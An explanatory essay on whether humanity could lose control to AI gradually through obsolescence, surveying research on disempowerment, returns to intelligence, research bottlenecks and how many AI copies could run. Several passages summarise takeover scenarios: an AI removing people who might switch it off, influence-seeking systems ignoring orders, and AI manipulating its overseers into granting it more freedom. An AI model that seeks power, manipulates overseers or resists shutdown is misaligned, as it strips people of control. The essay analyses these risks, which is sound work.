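# Could humanity lose control to AI through slow obsolescence, without a takeover?

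## What would it mean to lose control to AI without a takeover?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming, planning and weighing evidence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) traces the fear of losing control to thinking machines to the novelist Samuel Butler, who raised the possibility of machines dominating humanity in 1863, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control.

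Most accounts of losing control to AI describe a system far cleverer than its makers that escapes and seizes power. A smaller body of work, much of it written since 2019, describes a gradual loss of control without a takeover. People hand over one task after another because machines do it better or more cheaply, until hardly anything important depends on people. Once people no longer matter to the running of an economy or a state, they have little say in it.

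### Control on paper and in practice

Here, people control an institution or a machine if they can in practice set its goals, challenge its decisions and reverse them. They can lose that ability while keeping the legal right to do those things. British monarchs, for example, still have the right to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. Using the right became so damaging for the monarch that everyone stopped taking it into account.

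Something similar could happen to a company board. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which directors try to change course against the advice of their AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI had a far better business strategy. The directors keep their seats and votes, but they can't use them to overrule the AI without hurting the company. In the same scenario, government officials can no longer challenge the AI systems behind key services because they don't understand them well enough to change anything successfully.

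Reliance on AI can also become too hard to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares it to reliance on the power grid, which a country could switch off in principle, but only by doing itself immense harm. The paper applies the same reasoning to armed forces. A state that stripped the AI out of its military would be weaker than its rivals, so it would keep the AI, even though no machine had seized control. These cases are all imagined, and they show how control could be lost but not how likely that is.

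### Takeover and obsolescence

A takeover is an event or campaign in which AI systems seize power from people against their will. The usual story involves superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task, and rests on two ideas that Kasirzadeh sets out. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, good or bad. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help with nearly every final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates these ideas with a thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material.

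The picture has serious defenders today. In her introduction to an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez says he expects the default path to end in takeover and human extinction, because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people. He gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of reaching a better future through international agreements and democratic decisions about what values such systems should have.

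Obsolescence means that AI does nearly everything that economies and governments once needed people for, as well or better and more cheaply. This can happen without anyone seizing power. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, two writers on AI risk, called their blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra wrote in *What we're doing here* that its purpose was to prepare for a time when AI might make all the most important decisions. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper urged developers to stop before training a model "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely".

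People can be obsolete without being powerless. Pensioners, for example, are obsolete in the labour market but can still vote, own a house and sue the council. Gradual disempowerment goes further than obsolescence. It is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, states and culture through many small steps, without coordinated power-seeking by AI. Anyone who believes this could happen has to explain why humans would not keep their votes and property even if all of them became obsolete as workers.

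### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people directing them want), made an early and influential attempt to describe this kind of loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I starts with a limit of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But if they want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her winning would help bring about the kind of society he wants, they can't rely on trial and error, because no quick test gives the answer.

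Many things people care about have a measurable proxy that is close but not identical. Reported crime is a proxy for crime, and wealth on paper is a proxy for real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the proxy because it is easier. Christiano expects machine learning, the method behind modern AI, to widen the gap between what is pursued and what people care about, because it tries enormous numbers of strategies against a measured target. In his scenario, companies pursue profit until that mostly means manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors who want to change the world with their money end up with advisers who merely persuade them that they have.

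People would notice some of this, and for a while they could respond by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system would grow too complicated for unaided human reasoning. Repairs would then rely on more trial and error, aimed at another proxy, and millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, would together resist large reforms. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, and educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano doubts there would be any single point at which a consensus recognised the failure.

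How far this is from a takeover is open to dispute. Christiano describes it as what happens if alignment fails, and pairs it with a Part II in which some AI systems seek influence. In Part II, military leaders might one day issue an order and find that nobody carries it out, "despite their nominal authority". This would happen quietly, but it would still be a takeover, because systems that wanted influence would have taken it. Even Part I may end closer to force than its tone suggests. A reader objected in a comment on the post that such writing leaves people picturing a future without robot armies. If AI systems with bad goals run everything, the reader argued, they also run or build whatever military power counts, and people could not win it back even if they united. The objection seems right about how the process may end, but it doesn't refute Christiano's point that people would give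 up a great deal before any fight started.

### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh instead classifies existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or of a decline in humanity's prospects from which it cannot recover, by how the catastrophe comes about. The *decisive* hypothesis is that AI causes it through an abrupt, large-scale event. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each look minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

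She illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals get into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too fast for workers to retrain. These harms interact. For example, a government that steps up surveillance provokes resistance, responds with more surveillance, and weakens its democratic institutions each time.

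Her distinction is useful because it connects today's harms from AI with human extinction, which are often treated as separate subjects. But the gradual path she describes differs from obsolescence because it ends with a triggering event and a collapse, and society visibly breaks down along the way. An obsolescent society might run better than any before it, with full shops and trains on time. That makes obsolescence harder to spot and harder to call a catastrophe.

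### The argument in six claims

The fullest statement comes from Jan Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They set out to show that ordinary, incremental improvements in AI could be enough to cost people their influence. 80,000 Hours breaks the case into six claims, which run as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly serve human interests today.
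2. Several things keep them that way, among them elections, consumers' choices and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. A system that relies less on human labour and thought, and more on AI, will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may win key roles from people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which could push the systems further off course.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become likelier to follow, much as powerful economic interests have long swayed governments.
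6. People could therefore lose their influence step by step, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

80,000 Hours defends claim 1, which sounds optimistic given wars and pollution, as a statement about the net result: people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The argument depends most on claim 3. It assumes that the need for people explains much of what claim 2 describes, so elections and markets would protect people less well without that need. Anyone who thinks a good constitution can protect people on its own will reject claim 3. Claim 5 rules out an obvious remedy, since people who lost control of the economy might otherwise use the state to regain it.

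None of the six involves a power-seeking AI. This is the sharpest difference from Christiano, because Kulveit and colleagues intend their argument to hold even where each system follows human directions. Whether it does is disputed.

### What dependence on people does

The key idea in claims 2 and 3 is dependence on people. Economies, states and cultures rely on human participation, which gives them a reason to serve people. For example, when someone buys a cup of coffee, the money goes to the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver, the farmer and the tax office. Nobody involved needs to care about anyone else. But the barista can quit, the farmer can grow something else, and the customer can go to another café. Because each can withhold something the others want, each gets treated tolerably well. The government lives off the taxes, so it has a reason to keep the roads open and the streets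 safe.

If machines grow, ship and brew the coffee, the customer can still go to another café, provided she has money, but the people who used to do those jobs can no longer exert influence by withholding their work. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit pull towards human preferences that comes from needing people to take part. The customer's choice is an explicit control and survives for now. Automation has removed the barista's threat to leave, which was part of the implicit pull, without anyone voting for that change.

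Companies could also stop needing human customers. In *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a scenario in which fully automated companies find it quicker to deal with each other. They gradually form a closed loop, a "production web", in which they make things for one another. Productivity rises sharply, and firms that keep human workers can't match the prices and fall behind. Once the loop closes, the companies don't need people as workers or buyers, and less and less of what they do benefits people. It is uncertain how close a real economy could come to this, but the scenario shows that consumer choice protects people only while companies are selling to them.

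It also suggests why people would go along with this, since handing over is the sensible thing to do at each step. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks gives the example of a firm whose AI has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed human descriptions. Someone realises that they could skip the descriptions and just ask for a new campaign based on what has worked before. The AI now makes a decision that people used to make, though no one has surrendered anything. Hendrycks also describes AI systems that manipulate their overseers into granting them more freedom, which is a takeover story, but the advertising example involves no manipulation.

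After competition has pushed people out of some roles, habit and the desire to seem respectable may push them out of the rest. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that once machines are the better alternative, involving people in important decisions will look irresponsible.

### Poorer, or only smaller

Disempowerment comes in degrees, and two of them are often confused. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks while they stay comfortable or grow richer. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

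People can get richer while losing influence, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and all of it goes to people. Later it produces 10,000 units, of which people get 200. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 100% to 2%. They can afford good food and good doctors, but if they want to preserve a valley and whoever controls the other 98% wants a data centre there, they will probably lose.

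Some people would take that bargain. 80,000 Hours grants that certain versions of "disempowerment" might look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose to hand over control. The worry is about a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse, and about relative disempowerment becoming absolute. People with 2% of the influence live well only as long as whoever holds the rest lets them, and they have little to bargain with.

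### Who would be in charge?

"Losing control to AI" can describe very different outcomes, which writers often fail to distinguish. In one, AI systems are in control, meaning that their goals determine what happens. A takeover would lead to this, but so might people deferring to AI for long enough. In another, usually called power concentration, a few people have control and everyone else has lost it. Tom Davidson, another of 80,000 Hours' interviewees, has examined how AI might let a tiny group seize power in a coup. If obedient machines replace soldiers and civil servants, a ruler no longer needs the consent of the people who did those jobs.

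It's also possible that nobody might be in control, as in the production web. Critch and Russell describe the companies' objectives as a loose mixture of profit, size, market share and status, all learned by imitating human managers. No person or AI chose the direction of the whole system. Markets and arms races have always been somewhat like this, but until now they have needed people to keep them going.

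The same slow process could lead to any of these outcomes, and a remedy for one may not prevent another. Making AI perfectly obedient would rule out an AI with its own goals, but it would also help a would-be dictator. Breaking up the largest AI companies might hinder the dictator but intensify the competition that drives a production web.

### How gradual is gradual?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against assuming that "gradual" means over generations. He uses the word in contrast to the standard story of sudden takeover, much as a "slow takeoff" in AI is slow only compared with an overnight one. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that small steps might follow one another quickly. A laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and if those AIs did AI research, they might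 develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s, AI would probably outdo the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer. Perhaps within another year or two, Cotra thinks, such systems could be running the robots and factories that make more of them. Others expect the benefits of AI to take 50 or 100 years to spread. Gradual disempowerment could happen at either pace, because it requires many steps, none of them decisive, and those could take five years or fifty. A faster pace would leave people much less time to object.

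Whether humanity could lose control this way depends on several separate claims. AI would have to keep improving fast enough to matter or, if extra intelligence stops helping, large numbers of systems only as capable as skilled people would have to be enough. Human work would have to stop mattering to the economy, and owning wealth would have to be a poor substitute for being needed. Governments would have to become less answerable to citizens whose work and taxes they can do without. People would have to come to want AI to decide for them, or find that they can't avoid it. All of this would have to happen even if the machines do as they are told, and go so far before people notice and act that they can no longer reverse it.

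## Do the returns to intelligence run out, and is progress slow?

People who doubt that AI will change much often say that intelligence saturates, meaning that beyond some point more of it adds little. They can mean three different things by this, and any one could be true without the others.

The cost claim is that each further gain in AI's intelligence takes more research and computing capacity than the one before, until nobody can afford the next. The effect claim is that each gain adds less than the one before to what a system can get done in the real world. The ceiling claim is that no mind can be much more intelligent than a clever person.

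In chess, the returns to intelligence have run out in one sense but not in others. Programs play far better than any person, so the ceiling on chess skill isn't near the human level. A program that can beat the world champion runs on an ordinary phone, so cost isn't an obstacle either. But a still stronger program would change almost nothing outside chess.

AI could make people obsolete just by doing what they do equally well for less money. Rising costs would prevent that if they stopped progress before AI reached that point. A ceiling slightly above the human level wouldn't prevent it. It is less clear whether shrinking effects would, because that depends on what is limiting them.

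### Does each gain cost more than the last?

I. J. Good, a statician who had worked with Alan Turing, suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement each improvement would lead to. He compared this process to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

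The claim that further gains take ever more effort corresponds to a k below one, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, steady gains take exponentially growing effort. If effort w improves a system by log(w), for example, an effort of 1,000 improves it by about 6.9, using natural logarithms. Adding those 6.9 units to the effort gives an improvement of log(1,006.9), which is still about 6.9. Yudkowsky imagines that in such a world engineers would build a copy of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would get only slightly more done than one. People would remain cheaper to employ, and life would go on much as before for centuries.

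Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. He points out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits that this is a great oversimplification. He also describes a "combustion", a scenario between the fizzle and the explosion, in which AI takes on a growing part of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up without any one system racing ahead. Gradual disempowerment fits most naturally with combustion.

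Some recent findings look like early signs of a slowdown. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, has required more expensive models. But the paper also describes the falling cost of running AI, which matters more for obsolescence. An employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper only needs a model that is good enough at bookkeeping, and that model gets cheaper even if the next advance at the frontier costs more.

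Data could also run short. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's public training methods and each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model design cut it only 3.7-fold. People won't write another internet's worth of text, so progress in pretraining could stall if text that AI writes for training turns out to be a poor substitute. Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to expect that. They also warn that large models may depend less on carefully chosen data than the small ones they trained.

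So far, progress has not slowed. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, ahead of the trend.

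This is weaker evidence against the cost claim than it seems. The distance between two scores on the index depends on the statistical model behind it, so a point is not a fixed amount of intelligence. Developers have also been using several times more compute every year, and steady gains from rapidly growing inputs are roughly what the cost claim predicts.

It is also unclear whether AI progress is compounding. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up at around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Its pace didn't change, possibly because developers hadn't aimed their training at that kind of task. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at companies one by one and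 found that the pace doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. If AI were already speeding up its own development in a compounding way, we would expect the frontier to have sped up twice. It looks more as if the two companies learned the same technique a year apart.

### The jump in 2026

Something did change at OpenAI in 2026, but people disagree about what it means. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks such as mathematics and coding well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. It is the average of −log(p) over all the words, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Loss normally falls more and more slowly as compute grows, which is the simplest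 form of the cost claim.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluator METR, examined it with colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They report that the loss of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

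The recent fast progress may have a more ordinary explanation than a new era of self-improvement. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived all at once. This fits the record, because the fast period followed an unusually flat one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

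Loss also leaves out a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. For example, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss may also improve without a matching rise in capability scores. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts OpenAI's speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, but its researchers see no matching jump in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra written output, so test scores can rise while loss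 hardly changes.

Other measurements also show fast progress. METR estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It found that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019 (recounted in Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

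This evidence makes it hard to believe that AI has already stalled. A weaker form of the cost claim still holds, because developers are still paying much more for each year's gains and can continue only while they have enough money, data and electricity. If those ran short, the effect on people's jobs and influence would depend on how capable AI had become by then and how cheaply developers could run it.

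### Is there a ceiling just above the human level?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks that intelligence has an upper bound and that people picture it wrongly. In posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in Asia Times, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how much a mind gets out of the information it has. He says improving it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower, and that at some point the ball is already very round. He grants that clever people aren't quite at the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can get most of those advantages by using tools.

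A ratio does have a maximum, but people could be near it or far below it. A power station that turns 90% of its fuel's energy into electricity can produce at most a ninth more from the same fuel, while one that turns 10% into electricity could produce up to ten times as much. Chollet's argument works only if people are already near the maximum, and the posts assert this without measuring it.

The returns to intelligence may run out, at least for some tasks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important predictions have a high "irreducible error", which remains however clever the forecaster is, because the outcome depends partly on chance. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Smith adds the example of chaotic systems, in which a tiny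 mistake in measuring the present grows into a huge mistake about the future. Extra intelligence can't correct this because the necessary information is missing.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of argument in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that AI will run into limits, but argue that nothing puts those limits close to the human range. Human intelligence has many limits too, and it still took people to the moon and left chimpanzees far behind. It would also be odd if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum, since a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre doesn't.

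This counters the argument that because there are limits, AI can't go far beyond people. But it doesn't show that AI could go far beyond us, because the comparison with chimpanzees only shows how far we are beyond them.

Mathematics is the clearest evidence that AI has room to surpass people in at least some fields. Smith reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. He also says AI has become much better at forecasting, which Narayanan and Kapoor chose as a task where people are close to the limit. But Smith doubts that the pattern holds everywhere. Talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, he writes, but Tao's advice about where to have lunch would probably be no better than any other clever person's, perhaps because there is nothing more to know about that choice.

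Smith also questions Chollet's assumption that people with good tools could keep up. Colleagues can only combine what they know by putting it into words, and some patterns may be too complicated for that. Language might be one. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little success, and then AI learned to write fluently without anyone finding them. Smith's other example is the German company Zeiss, which makes extremely precise mirrors using thousands of small tricks spread among employees who couldn't write them all down. An AI that watched all the employees at once might learn these tricks without being cleverer than they are.

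AI ability in mathematics doesn't seem to be capped near the human level, though it may be in other fields. Even if no AI ever has much better medical judgement than a good doctor, a hospital could still replace its doctors with an AI that was just as good, cost a hundredth as much and never needed sleep.

### What slows the world down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers the effect claim in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits:

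- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and no amount of thought makes them hurry.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but few experimental results with which to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and fears. A new drug has to go through clinical trials, for example.
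- The laws of physics forbid some things altogether.

Despite these limits, Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because intelligence can find ways around some of them, for example by speeding up experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much slower pace. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and both from the years people and organisations take to learn to use those products. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. So far the world looks more like their account. Smith finds that employment has not changed much and that productivity growth has been decent but not amazing, although he thinks machines are already becoming smarter than people.

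They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People became powerful through tools and institutions rather than better brains, since their brains have hardly changed in thousands of years. So a very intelligent AI could still have little power if people refused to give it any. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence automatically brings control, but a much weaker answer to gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over the power themselves because each handover benefits them.

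### Jones's model of bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models Amodei's question mathematically. In his model, AI's effect on the pace of research depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

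The simplest case is a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If AI does a share s of the work A times faster, and nothing else changes, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/A)

Suppose AI can do 90 days' worth of a 100-day project 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup can never exceed 10 times. But if AI could do 99% of the work at the same 100-fold speed, the project would go about 50 times faster, so widening the range of tasks AI can do helps far more than making it faster at the same ones.

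Jones generalises this with a number, θ, that sets how the outputs of different tasks combine. At θ = 1 they combine as an ordinary average, so a very high output in one task raises the overall result. At θ = −1, the value that matches Amdahl's law, they combine as a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the weakest tasks. For example, if two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean only rises to 2.

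Jones has evidence that real research is closer to the harmonic mean. In an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, he estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. That study looked at differences between people on research teams, so its results may not apply to machines. But Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and economics has not sped up by anything close to that much.

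The cap of 10 isn't quite the end of the matter, because it assumes that nobody moves money or staff to the slow part. In Jones's model a laboratory does exactly that. Once AI does 90% of the tasks for next to nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining tenth, which is ten times what it spent there before. If that makes the tenth go ten times faster, the cap rises from 10 to 100. In general, at θ = −1, the largest possible speed-up is

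1 / (ρ(1 − m))²

where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do, and m is the share of the research budget that already goes on machines. Jones takes m to be a third. If infinitely capable AI took over 90% of human tasks, research could then go up to 225 times faster. If it took over only 25%, research could go only 4 times faster. And if AI became infinitely good at the tasks machines do already but took over no new ones, research would go just 2.25 times faster.

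The higher caps apply only if more money can speed up the slow part. A laboratory can speed up data analysis by hiring more analysts. But hiring more doctors won't shorten a five-year wait to see whether patients relapse, so the limit from Amdahl's law is a better guide in that case.

Even limited returns to intelligence can have large effects over time. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth only from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years.

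### Who or what is the bottleneck?

Human influence depends less on how much AI speeds things up than on what remains slow. If the remaining bottleneck is human work, AI makes people more valuable. Suppose, in Jones's formula for the research budget, that people do 10% of the tasks and θ is −1. People receive 10% of the budget if machines are no more cost-effective than people, 53% if machines are 100 times more cost-effective, and 92% if machines are 10,000 times more cost-effective. At that point, machines' work is so cheap that nearly all the money goes to the tasks only people can do. Those people could do a lot of damage by stopping work, which gives everyone else a reason to keep them happy.

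If the bottleneck is physics, experiments or energy, progress may be just as slow, but the delay doesn't help people, because it gives them no bargaining power. For example, if AI designs a drug and robots give it to mice, the project must still wait a year for the mice to age. The money goes to whoever owns the laboratory and the power station.

Most of Amodei's limits, including the speed of cells, missing data, chaos and the laws of physics, hold AI back without making people necessary, except where gathering the data still takes human labor. Only the constraints that people impose through law and custom directly keep people involved. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription keeps doctors employed for as long as the rule lasts, whether or not the signature is useful.

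Human bottlenecks are also likely to be less permanent than physical ones. When most of a budget goes to the few tasks people still do, developers have the most reason to automate those tasks. Jones calculates how good AI would have to be to make research ten times faster. If people kept more than about half of their present research tasks, no AI would be good enough. If they kept 40%, machines would have to become 100 times more productive, but if they kept 20%, machines would have to become only 10 times more productive. As people do fewer of the tasks, less capable AI can produce large gains.

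The effect claim is therefore the best supported of the three, and it is a good reason to doubt that a brilliant AI would transform everything overnight. But it protects people less than it seems to, because it gives no reason to think that humans will do the steps that remain slow.

### How far along is AI, and how long might it take?

In programming, at least, people were still doing some of the slow steps in early 2026. METR reported that March, in its informal *Notes* series, that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes written by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Someone still has to identify those changes, and under Amdahl's law the checking soon becomes the slow part. This makes rising test scores weaker evidence that jobs will disappear. The finding is less informative about how long people will have to do the checking, since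 the models writing the code keep changing.

Forecasts of when AI will take over whole fields of work differ widely. Thomas Kwa's simple model, also in METR's notes, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in how developers train AI could come as early as 2027. Cotra expects AI to outdo the best experts at remote work by the early 2030s. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

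These people are not all predicting the same thing. AI research happens largely on computers, and Jones expects superintelligence to speed up fields like software design enormously, while drug development might speed up only modestly. Someone could consistently expect AI research to be automated in 2032 and everything else much later. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many bottlenecks lie outside the computer and how quickly AI or money can remove them. Even 2040 is not very distant, since someone who started work at 22 in 2026 would be only 36.

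## What could AIs do that are as capable as people but not superintelligent?

Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can do from a computer, and not much more. It could design a bridge or run a payroll, but no better than a good engineer or accountant. Even if AI never became more intelligent than that, it would have several other advantages over people.

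### The advantages of being software

The most important advantage of such AIs is that they can be copied. A new tax lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but once one AI can do tax law, running a second takes only chips and electricity. Developers can also improve every copy at once by correcting a mistake in the model, whereas a law firm has to teach each trainee separately.

Software doesn't need rest either. Someone who works eight hours a day, 230 days a year, works 1,840 hours. A program that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many.

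Speed is harder to estimate. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI assume that people think at about 380 words a minute. AI models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 8 tokens a second. Leading models generate about 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user, four to seven times as fast, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). But a model often needs more tokens than a person would. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million. At 35 tokens a second, one copy would take between 48 minutes and eight hours to write that many. So a single copy in 2025 wasn't reliably faster than a programmer, though several copies could sometimes split the work.

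AI's cost advantage is clearer. Denain and colleagues estimate that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 for an engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. The gap is likely to widen. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Copies should also find it easy to work together, because one can pass its complete notes to another in seconds and they don't compete for promotion. But they may still have different goals. Two copies of a model working for opposite sides in a lawsuit would argue against each other.

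### Karnofsky's estimate

In his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of a human-level AI there might be. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need, partly by comparing it to the human brain.

Karnofsky supposes that a developer creates human-level AI in about 2036, as a single system that comes out of a single training run. He also assumes that training the system takes far more computing than running it. The developer would then already have enough hardware to run a great many copies:

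copies = training compute / (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

In his footnotes, Karnofsky uses figures of 10³⁰ operations for training, each a single step of arithmetic, and 10¹⁴ operations a second for running one copy. The same amount of computation as training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the developer could run about 317 million copies for a year. That would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age (Karnofsky gives 5–10%), and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

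This starting population could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, so Karnofsky thinks there might quickly be billions of copies. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that one could make the entire case for extreme concern about AI while assuming it never becomes smarter than a human. Wiblin added that computer chips might eventually do 99% of the thinking on Earth.

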